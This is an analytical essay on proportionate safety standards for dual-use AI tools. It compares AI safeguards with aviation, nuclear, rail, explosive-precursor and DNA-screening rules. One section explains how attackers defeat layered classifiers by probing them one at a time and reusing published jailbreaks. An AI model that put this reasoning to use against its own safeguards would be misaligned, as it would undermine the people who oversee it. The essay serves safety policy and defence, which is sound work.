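# Risk tolerance and proportionate safety standards for dual-use AI tools

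## What makes an AI tool dual-use, and what is a proportionate standard?

A dual-use AI tool is one whose legitimate and harmful uses draw on the same abilities. For example, someone who types "find vulnerabilities in my code" into an AI coding tool may want to repair a program before criminals attack it, or may have somebody else's program and be looking for a way in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which gives this example, acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have created friction for honest work, because it is hard to tell from such a request what the person wants.

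Biology has the same problem. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might somebody planning a weapon. The paper places such questions in a "grey zone", where the harm depends on who is asking and why. A safety system that sees only the text cannot distinguish these cases reliably, so it will turn away some researchers and help some attackers. Companies that offer such tools and governments that regulate them therefore have to decide how much misuse to prevent and how much to inconvenience doctors, biologists, programmers and security staff in doing so.

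Export-control officials were using the term "dual-use" for goods with both peaceful and military uses before it was applied to AI tools. BIS, the US export-control agency, applies it to civil items that also have uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union adopted its first laws on dual-use exports in 1994, according to SIPRI (2021), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. The current EU regulation also covers software and technology, according to its summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. In the life sciences, a 2012 US policy covers "dual-use research of concern", and Wybitul suggests that AI companies could build on it.

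In AI, the term "dual-use" has broadened to include harmful uses that are not military, such as extortion. What is being controlled has also changed. An export official rules on a shipment to a named buyer, while an AI company answers a stream of questions from people it may know only by an email address. TDWI's *The Double-Edged Problem* adds that a reactor and a bomb require different engineering, whereas the same unmodified language model can serve both a chemistry student and a poisoner.

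Misuse here means deliberately using a tool to cause harm. If a chatbot gives a nurse the wrong dose, that is an error rather than misuse, and it has different remedies.

Some abilities are much more suited to harmful use than others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts security requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, based on judgements about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Writing ransomware is prohibited because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. Penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to break into its own systems, counts as high-risk dual use because it is routine professional work that imitates crime. Debugging and installing patches are benign. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but it blocks them because the potential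 harm is so high.

### The parts of an AI product

Arguments about whether "an AI" is safe often treat the model, the system and the developer interface as the same thing. The *model* is the trained program that turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that drew on more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the *system*, which joins one or more models to other components such as a chat window or a content filter. The product a customer buys is a system in this sense. A *developer interface* (API) lets programmers send requests to the model from their own software, so that a hospital or a start-up can build a product on a model that another company runs.

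These distinctions matter because safeguards can differ between channels, so a finding about Claude's safeguards in one channel may not hold in another. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives vetted security professionals access to Claude models with less blocking. They can use these models through Anthropic's own app, its developer interface, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or another firm's coding tool. But Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic opens the programme there only to a limited class of customers. Anthropic does not offer the programme's most closely vetted tier through other firms' tools.

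There is a larger divide between hosted and open-weight models. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, directly or through a cloud partner, so the provider can monitor requests and can change or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), run them on their own machines and alter them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to release such models, points out that their release cannot be undone.

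*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, many abilities that a hosted product restricts today will be available without restriction within about a year. That weakens the case for some restrictions, though a year's head start may help defenders a good deal.

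### Layers of safeguards

A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. Developers combine several so that if one fails, another may still work, a strategy engineers call defence-in-depth. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI governance research institute GovAI, sorts current practice into two measures that act on the model, two that act on its deployment, and testing before release, which helps determine how strong the other measures should be.

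The earliest measure is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as costly and error-prone. Early evidence suggests it can work for specialised scientific knowledge but works less well for general tendencies such as toxic language.

Developers also train the model to decline harmful requests. These trained refusals cost little to run but are far from reliable. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on seven companies' models.

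Classifiers are smaller automated systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge risky. They have to be fast, which Wybitul notes can make them less capable than the model they guard. Developers also choose how cautious to make them. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" than for its earlier models, which catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more legitimate ones (false positives).

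Access checks give the provider information about the user that the request does not contain, such as an identity document, an employer or a professional certificate. Wybitul puts the cost of a standard identity check at under $2 per person.

Monitoring works over a longer period. The provider keeps records and looks for patterns across many requests, then restricts or closes suspicious accounts. Ziosi and colleagues point out that monitoring mainly detects problems. It reduces harm only if someone acts on the warning in time.

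Safety engineers in older industries rank such layers. Ziosi and colleagues describe the ranking in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions and warnings. Data filtering is AI's closest equivalent to inherently safe design. The ranking matters most for open-weight models, because classifiers, access checks and monitoring all depend on a provider between the user and the model. Trained refusals are included in the downloaded files, but a determined user can remove them. According to the Singapore Consensus, data filtering is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

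### Risk, residual risk and risk tolerance

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm, *p*, with its severity, *s*, most simply as the product *p × s*. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level with them in place. If safeguards stop a fraction *e* of attempts, the residual risk is roughly *p × (1 − e) × s*.

Suppose that, without safeguards, 50 people a year would each use a tool to commit a $100,000 fraud, for a total loss of $5 million. A classifier that stops nine in ten attempts cuts the loss to $500,000. A second layer that also stops nine in ten cuts it to $50,000, but only if the two layers fail independently. They may well not, because the people who get past the first layer are likely to be more skilled and so better than average at getting past the second. The loss would then be closer to $500,000.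 The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that some developers have begun exploring how to use safeguard tests to estimate the residual risk under the combined controls.

Another weakness of the product is that it is the same for one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, which hardly anyone regards as equivalent. The gravest misuses also have little or no historical record from which to estimate *p*, so the estimate rests on expert judgement.

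Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, how much is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, which the *International AI Safety Report* defines as the level of risk that an individual or organisation is willing to take on. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants turn their tolerance into numerical limits, but AI companies mostly do not. The definition fits a mountaineer, who accepts a risk to himself, better than it fits an AI company, because the victims of a misused AI tool are often people who never used it and had no say in how strict its safeguards should be.

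### What proportionate means

Bengio and colleagues hope, in the *International AI Safety Report*, that a clearer understanding of AI risks will let institutions respond to those risks in proportion to their severity and likelihood. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* adds that developers and governments have to reduce misuse without interfering too much with beneficial uses. A proportionate standard is therefore one whose strictness depends on the likelihood and severity of the harm and takes into account the burden on legitimate users. When a harm is grave and likely enough, the proportionate standard may be a flat refusal.

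Weighing harms and benefits does not require putting a price on each one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that formal cost-benefit analysis suits high-stakes, uncertain settings poorly because it handles unquantifiable harms badly. TDWI's article argues that the drawbacks of restriction are concrete and immediate while the harms of misuse are diffuse and uncertain, which creates steady pressure towards loosening restrictions. The pressure can also favour tighter restrictions, because one attack traced to a company's tool makes headlines while ten thousand needless refusals do not.

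Four inputs bear on any such standard.

*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if the misuse succeeded, and how many people it would reach. It can depend as much on the target as on the technique. For example, Anthropic lists security assessments of industrial control systems, telephone networks and payment systems as high-risk in their own right.

*Added likelihood* is how much more likely the tool makes the harm. Specialists call this marginal risk. Anthropic uses this idea when it aims to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot, and it is much less concerned about flaws that those models can already find.

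*Benefit lost* is what legitimate users give up, and averages can hide it. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that a crude system requiring verification for every pathogen-related question would affect only 0.85% of queries. But it could affect most of a virologist's queries. In security, some of the lost benefit is also lost safety, because flaws that defenders fail to find stay open to attackers. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more than attackers from finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly.

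*Reversibility* applies both to the harm and to the decision to release. Nobody can reverse an epidemic the way a bank can refund stolen money. A company that finds it has been too lax with a hosted model can tighten the classifier or restrict access, as Anthropic reserves the right to do with the access it grants to security professionals. It can do neither once it has published the model's weights. This is why the Singapore Consensus calls for tests of worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before the weights are released.

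The risk of answering a request to find flaws in a program depends on the model. If a hosted model is no better at the task than existing tools, answering adds little to the likelihood of harm and brings a large benefit, and the provider can correct a mistake. A proportionate standard would allow the request and monitor the account. The case for caution is far stronger for an open-weight model that outperforms everything else available, because it adds more to the likelihood of harm and its release cannot be reversed, even though the benefit to defenders has probably grown as well.

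### A standard for the tool or for its user

A safety standard can apply to the tool, setting what it will do for anyone with access, or to the user, setting what a person must show to get further access. OpenAI relies on standards for the user. TechRound, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access. For its GPT-5.5 model, OpenAI considers ordinary trusted access (fewer restrictions for verified users) sufficient for code review and malware analysis, and has a more specialised version for authorised break-in testing. Wybitul outlines a similar approach for biology, in which basic knowledge would be open to all, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and detailed questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate.

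The two kinds of standard, limits on the tool and checks on its users, can partly replace each other. When Anthropic explained the Fable 5 safeguards, it said it expected to block penetration testing and similar work until it had better ways of limiting access to people it could trust. It restricted everyone because it could not yet check users well enough.

Wybitul acknowledges that checking users ties their real identities to sensitive questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, and that it can shut out honest researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificates. Such checks are hardly possible for open-weight models, because anyone can run the files once they are public. Developers therefore have to build any caution they want into the model before release.

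## How do aviation, nuclear power and other industries decide what is safe enough?

Aircraft makers and reactor operators, much like developers of open-weight models, have to decide how much caution is enough before their product goes into use. Aviation and nuclear regulators have developed a handful of decision rules for this over decades. Some rules set a numerical limit on a risk. Others compare a risk with the cost of reducing it, or a new system with the one it replaces. All of them deal with accidents, and it is disputed whether they also suit deliberate misuse.

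### Aviation: one in a billion per flight-hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, grades each way an aircraft's systems can fail by how bad the effects would be. The worse the effects, the lower the probability it allows. The limits below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for makers of large aircraft.

| Grade of failure | Typical effects | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
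|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

An aircraft failure normally counts as catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour applies to each such failure separately, so an aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic failures could have a combined probability of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour.

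That is in fact where the number came from. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of 1 in 10 million for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard to check it against a shared total proved impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

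(1/1,000,000 × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The one-in-a-billion figure therefore rests on one approximate statistic and two round guesses. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed using it have proved acceptably safe in service, but does not rely on it alone. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. As a rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable the designer thinks it is. The FAA also uses probabilities only for "statistically controllable" hazards.

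Other industries use similar limits with different units. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a forum post that collects such figures, lists a limit of 1 in 100 million per hour for random hardware failures affecting all of a car's brakes. For commercial space launches in the US, it lists a limit of 1 in a million per launch for the risk to the most endangered member of the public.

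### Nuclear power: one person's risk of death per year

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from the risk to a person rather than from the machine. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets two levels for the annual risk that a person on or off the site will die from a radiation accident. Above 1 in 10,000, the risk is unacceptable. Below 1 in 1,000,000, it is broadly acceptable and inspectors should stop asking for improvements. Between the two levels, it is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

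*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the same two numbers "per plant-year", but ONR's figures are for the risk to one person per year. Some other countries do set limits per reactor. According to *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan), US operators must keep the chance of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that limit, 100 reactors would average one damaged core a century, and the damage might not cause any deaths. ONR's upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given person is killed.

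ONR took its bands from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's upper limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers a risk of 1 in a million a year very low because people already face a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime.

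When a risk is above the upper limit, fairness matters most, and large benefits to everyone else do not normally justify exposing one person to it. Costs and benefits matter more below that limit. If these bands are useful for thinking about AI misuse, the most useful part is probably the stricter limit for people who have not chosen the risk.

HSE describes its risk limits as guidelines and says that they "rarely bite", because most industries do much better than the limits require and public concern often matters more than the average risk. In the late 1990s, the average person in Britain had a 1 in 1.5 million chance per year of being killed by domestic gas, which was already below the broadly acceptable level. HSE took firm enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were putting tenants in danger by skipping cheap safety checks.

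The lower level is a policy choice too. In its consultation on the new draft, ONR (2026) renamed its "basic safety objectives" "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they guide inspectors' attention and are not targets for operators. It also proposed raising some of them, including the radiation dose to a person off the site from normal operation, below which inspectors give less scrutiny, from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year.

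### ALARP and gross disproportion

Between the two levels, British operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. They weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to reduce it, which ONR defines as money, time or trouble, citing a 1949 coal-mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. They may leave out a safety measure only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether an operator can afford the measure does not matter, and ONR holds small firms to the same standard as large ones.

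As a formula, an operator may reject a measure only if

*C > D × n × V*

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *n* is the expected number of deaths it averts, *V* is the value placed on averting one death and *D* is the disproportion factor, which is greater than 1.

Suppose a chemical plant has 25 years left to run. A new £5 million shut-off system would cut expected deaths from 0.05 a year to 0.01 a year, which averts one expected death over the plant's life. If the value per death averted is £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the system. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator has to spend up to £6 million, so it must install the system. With a factor of 2, the ceiling is £4 million, so the operator doesn't have to install it.

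The verdict depends on a disproportion factor that nobody has fixed. HSE insists that the disproportion must always be gross but does not define "gross", according to UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators. UKOPA suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. HSE acknowledges that the courts have offered little guidance. Its guidance on major accident hazards, *COMAH Safety Reports*, does say that the judgement should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

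How strictly to apply ALARP is now a political question in Britain. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* blamed an "overly conservative, process-driven culture" for disproportionate decisions and recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define how much risk is tolerable. In a law firm's commentary, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects the consequences to reach well beyond nuclear power. ONR intends to update its risk framework once a government expert panel on tolerability has reported. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind its bands.

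ALARP has an appeal for AI companies and their regulators because it presumes in favour of safety but still allows a measure to be rejected as too expensive. But someone would have to decide whose sacrifice counts. A shut-off system mostly costs the plant's owner money, whereas a stricter filter on an AI tool also hinders the doctors and programmers whose requests it blocks. If that loss counts, a factor of 3 in favour of safety means that society should accept up to £3 of lost legitimate benefit to prevent £1 of expected harm. Some people would accept that ratio for preventing harm from biological weapons but not from petty fraud.

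### GAMAB: at least as safe as the old system

French rail engineers use a rule that avoids putting a value on a life. GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one:

*R*(new) ≤ *R*(existing)

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes a French principle called GAMAB, which requires a new transport system to be overall at least as safe as an equivalent existing one. The word "overall" allows trade-offs, so a driverless metro could have slightly more accidents at its doors if it had far fewer collisions.

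GAMAB makes the old system's level of safety, good or bad, the minimum for the new one. It is easy to explain and hard to game as long as a comparable old system exists. It is a reasonable first test for an AI model that does roughly what last year's model did. But a model that can do something no earlier tool could do has no predecessor to be "at least as good" as. Scale is another problem, because a tool that is no riskier per use can still cause more total harm if ten times as many people use it.

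### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE has a separate criterion for major industrial sites because a limit on one person's risk does not distinguish an accident that kills one worker from one that kills a town. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is higher than 1 in 5,000 a year.

This is one point on a frequency-and-fatalities curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, how often per year an accident kills *N* or more people. The limit slopes downwards, so larger accidents have to be rarer. The version used by IGEM, the professional body for Britain's gas engineers, is

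*F* ≤ 0.01 ÷ *N*

That gives 1 in 1,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 5,000 for 50 and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000.

IGEM's line requires deadlier accidents to be rarer, but only in proportion to the number of deaths. For a site where only one accident is possible, killing exactly *N* people, it allows 0.01 expected deaths a year whatever *N* is, so it counts a thousand deaths as a thousand times as bad as one. ONR's draft principles set the upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people at 1 in 100,000 a year, where IGEM's line would allow 1 in 10,000. Anyone who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the sum of its deaths should prefer ONR's approach.

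HSE based its 1 in 5,000 limit on a judgement about one place, the oil and gas installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. British officials studied them in the 1970s and 1980s, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. The misuse of an AI model differs even more from an accident at an oil refinery, so applying the 1 in 5,000 figure is not justified there. The principle that tolerance should fall at least as fast as deaths rise seems much safer to borrow.

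HSE is also stricter about new exposure to risk than about existing exposure. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would be more than 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. HSE reasons that refusing permission for new houses costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safer. The same reasoning supports extra caution before releasing a model's weights.

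### The engineering behind the numbers

Engineers in these industries calculate a risk and compare it with a limit, but they also have working habits that make a system safer even when the calculation is wrong.

These industries leave safety margins for what they can't predict. The FAA recommends factors of safety to cover conditions that nobody can define or foresee, and ONR expects operators to offset uncertainty with conservative assumptions. ONR also asks operators to check the combined effect of those assumptions, because many cautious assumptions multiplied together can produce an absurd answer. AI companies leave a similar margin when they set a classifier to block more than it needs to.

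They build independent layers. ONR describes five levels of defence:

1. Design the plant so that faults are unlikely.
2. Detect abnormal operation early and correct it.
3. Stop a fault from becoming an accident.
4. Limit a severe accident.
5. Protect people from whatever escapes.

Most AI safeguards are in the first three levels. Much of what would limit the damage after a successful misuse, such as fast software repairs or disease surveillance, is outside the AI company's control.

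Engineers also check whether backup systems are independent of each other. The FAA wants them to look for equipment that sits close enough together for one failure to damage the rest, for outside events such as a fire or a bird strike, and for shared errors in design or maintenance. For example, two backup pumps do not provide two layers of defence if the same technician fitted both wrongly.

These industries report incidents and learn from them. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. In British nuclear power, operators have to review their safety regularly, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects those reviews to use lessons from incidents elsewhere in the industry.

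Finally, British nuclear operators write a safety case, which the regulator, ONR, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe at each stage of its life. Its arguments link claims, such as "the reactor will shut down if the pumps fail", to evidence such as test results. At the design stage the safety case is mostly a statement of intent, but by the time the plant operates it needs developed arguments and evidence. The site licence requires an adequate safety case, which puts the burden of proof on the operator rather than the regulator.

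Safety cases can degenerate into paperwork. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* recommended returning them to their original purpose of serving operators, instead of being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), deputy director Colin Tait similarly described the aim as restoring "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk". ONR also warns in its draft that writing a safety case does not by itself make anything safe.

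### An attacker is not a random fault

The most serious objection to applying these methods to AI misuse is that failure rates describe chance faults, such as a valve wearing out, whereas an attacker looks for the moment when a failure would do the most damage.

Suppose a classifier misses 1 in 1,000 harmful requests picked at random. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of getting at least one through. They can then reuse the successful request and publish it. For everyone who copies it, the miss rate is close to 100% until the provider responds.

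Layered safeguards have the same problem. Two independent filters that each miss 1 in 1,000 requests should together miss 1 in a million. But if an attacker can tell which filter stopped an attempt, they can work on one filter at a time and find a way past both in a few thousand attempts instead of about a million. Once someone shares a method that beats both filters, both fail every time it is used.

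*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) applies aviation methods to AI. It proposes that a public authority should set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether the system stays under that limit. The test makes many small random changes to an input, records how confident the system becomes in a wrong answer, and uses this to estimate how often the system would fail. In a study of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where other researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were within 1% of it. The paper claims to cover only the system's own internal failures, not malicious attacks.

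Regulators in the older industries make the same distinction. The FAA applies its probabilities only to statistically controllable hazards, which do not include an intelligent opponent. ONR's safety principles cover accidents, and it has a separate set for security. So anyone who asks for "aviation-level safety" against AI misuse, and means one in a billion, is applying the figure to deliberate attacks, which it does not cover even for aircraft.

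This objection does not apply to the rule against catastrophic single failures, because that rule does not rely on probability. An aircraft designer has to assume that any one component will fail on any flight and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. An AI developer can likewise assume that somebody will break any one safeguard, and check what else would hinder that person from causing serious harm. If nothing would, the design is inadequate, however low the measured miss rate.

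Looking for common causes, which can make several safeguards fail at once, also applies to AI tools, and it matters more when there are attackers. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss some of the same attacks. A classifier and an identity check are less likely to fail together, because a prompt that fools the classifier doesn't help an attacker forge a passport.

### Little data and no single use

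The other two objections concern measurement. The officials who certified Concorde could start from a known accident rate, but no such rate exists for mass-casualty attacks carried out with AI, so ALARP's arithmetic becomes very unstable. With the values from the chemical plant (£2 million per death averted and a factor of 3), a safeguard that averts 0.01 expected deaths justifies spending £60,000, while one that averts 10 justifies £60 million. Expert estimates of the deaths averted could easily differ by that factor of 1,000 for the gravest misuses.

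A general-purpose AI tool also has no single operating context, whereas engineers test an aircraft's systems across the conditions in its flight manual. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a general model can do depends on how people prompt it and which other tools they connect it to. They add that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time after even minor changes in wording.

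Flight-hours are a suitable unit for aircraft, and person-years for people living near a reactor, but even the unit is unclear for AI, where a limit could be per request, per user or per year. A limit of one serious failure per billion requests would still allow one every day in a service that answered a billion requests a day.

Defenders of numerical limits reply that nuclear and aviation regulators also set their first targets under great uncertainty. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure did come from rough assumptions, and HSE recalls that many experts thought nuclear risks too uncertain to quantify. Waiting for good data can also mean setting no limit until after an accident. Behrens and Özcan note that risk limits often came surprisingly late, after a disaster had forced regulators to act. The United States, for example, adopted safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several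 major failures, including that of the Teton Dam in 1976.

I think this reply defeats the argument that uncertainty rules out any target, but it is much weaker against the objection about attackers. Aviation's rough number became trustworthy because decades of flying tested it. Attackers, unlike metal fatigue, change their methods in response to new rules, so a year without incidents is weaker evidence that an AI safeguard works.

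Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which companies state how much risk is too much, for instance by limiting how far a model may raise the likelihood of a given amount of cybercrime damage. Companies would use that limit to help decide which model abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those abilities, which are easier to measure than risk. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues also warn that strict limits could reward artificially low risk estimates. Zamalloa-Chion shares that worry and does not want regulation "asking for fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments".

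Two other practices from the older industries don't require a probability estimate. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR lets its inspectors focus on how bad the consequences could be instead of on a doubtful estimate of how likely they are. HSE expects every operator to follow recognised good practice as a minimum, whatever the operator's own risk estimate. Good practice for AI is still changing quickly, so somebody would have to keep updating the minimum.

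Safety cases can also be used for AI, provided that their claims change. A developer can claim that a person with a given level of skill would need a certain number of weeks to get past the safeguards, and that its monitoring would probably catch them sooner, and cite the results of hired testers' attempts as evidence. It cannot credibly claim, however, that misuse will happen less than once in a million years. ONR expects operators to update a safety case after incidents and new findings. If someone published a new jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer could repair the safeguard and revise the case within days. The safety case for an open-weight model has to account for every later alteration on the day of release.

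## How are other useful but misusable products controlled?

Aviation and nuclear rules mostly deal with machines that break. Governments also have decades of experience with products that people misuse on purpose. Those products are a closer comparison for AI safeguards, because a few dangerous customers hide among many harmless ones. Four cases have a long enough record to learn from: the chemicals in homemade explosives, made-to-order DNA, encryption and hacking software, and risky research in biology.

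### Explosive precursors

Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser and hairdressers use hydrogen peroxide as bleach, but terrorists have made bombs with both. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) controls such chemicals, known as explosives precursors, mainly according to their strength. Anyone can buy hydrogen peroxide of up to 12%, which is enough to bleach hair. Countries may license people to buy solutions of up to 35% if they can show a need. The general public cannot buy high-nitrogen ammonium nitrate, but farmers can, even if they farm part-time, because they count as professional users.

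Before selling a restricted chemical to a professional, sellers must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use. Sellers and online marketplaces must also report any transaction they find suspicious, and they have 24 hours to do so.

The previous rules, from 2013, seem to have done little harm to honest users. According to the European Parliament's summary of an official review, they reduced the amount of precursors on the market, and the supply chain reported no significant disturbance or economic loss. However, sellers' reports would not show whether hobby chemists had given up.

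It is much less clear whether the rules prevented attacks. The same review found that countries were receiving more reports of suspicious purchases, disappearances and thefts. These reports give the police more to investigate, but they could have increased because shopkeepers became more alert or because more people were trying to make bombs. Attackers in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016 used homemade explosives while the 2013 rules were in force. The Standing Committee on Precursors (2024), an expert group that helps countries apply the rules, explains that the EU tightened them in 2019 because the threat remained high and kept changing. In 2020, the European Commission adopted a programme to collect data on the new regulation's results, which may eventually make the effect clearer.

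### Made-to-order DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence as text to a supplier, which makes the DNA and mails it back. Most customers want the DNA for purposes such as vaccines, diagnostic tests and industrial biotechnology, but someone could also order the genetic material of a dangerous pathogen without ever having had a sample. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this concern to 2002, when scientists in New York State showed they could produce working poliovirus from synthetic material.

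When suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids screen orders, they check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with known "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and a human expert examines any match. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent standards from governments and industry agree that suppliers should verify every customer's identity but ask for proof of legitimate use only when an order contains a sequence of concern. Most customers therefore face little more than an identity check.

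The supplier pays for this screening. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer is legitimate, and calls cost a major barrier to wider screening. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out that the burden of screening grows as DNA gets cheaper and the volume of orders increases. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper method that involved no human analysis, only an automated comparison with a preselected list that they would keep updating. Critics thought it was worse than what many firms already did, and the two companies soon withdrew it.

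Screening tools do well on standard tests, but screening can fail against a skilled buyer who tries to evade it. The US standards agency NIST sent unlabelled test sequences to the developers of screening tools. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. But in 2024 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed test orders designed to evade screening, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The MIT team had far more skill than most criminals, so its result is closer to a worst case than to an average. Still, it shows that the miss rate on ordinary orders is a poor guide to how well screening will stop a determined attacker.

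US officials have changed the scope of DNA screening several times. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2004 law against making smallpox that covered any virus sharing more than 85% of the smallpox gene sequence. That arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA makers worried that filling an innocent order might help somebody commit a serious crime. In 2006, a federal advisory board recommended repealing the provision. The first government guidance on screening, in 2010, was voluntary and aimed to catch dangerous sequences of 200 units or more. The 2023 version lowered that to 50. A draft of the 2024 rules would have flagged any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin source. After objections, the final version flagged only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, which spared researchers who work on a dangerous microbe's other genes.

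A White House policy issued on November 5, 2026 requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, explains that NIST will now verify screening systems, whereas the 2024 rules relied mostly on suppliers' own assurances. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that suppliers must screen every order of 50 units or more and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher can lose their funding immediately for a violation and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

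The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. How much that matters depends on how suppliers react. A 2015 report cited by Epstein and colleagues found that federally funded researchers made up a very large share of US customers, so suppliers would have a strong incentive to comply. NTI replies that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost, and that screening firms already have to compete with firms that don't screen. It wants Congress to cover every supplier, and two bipartisan bills would move in that direction. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that compliant US firms would gain a commercial advantage because others would lose access to the world's largest market.

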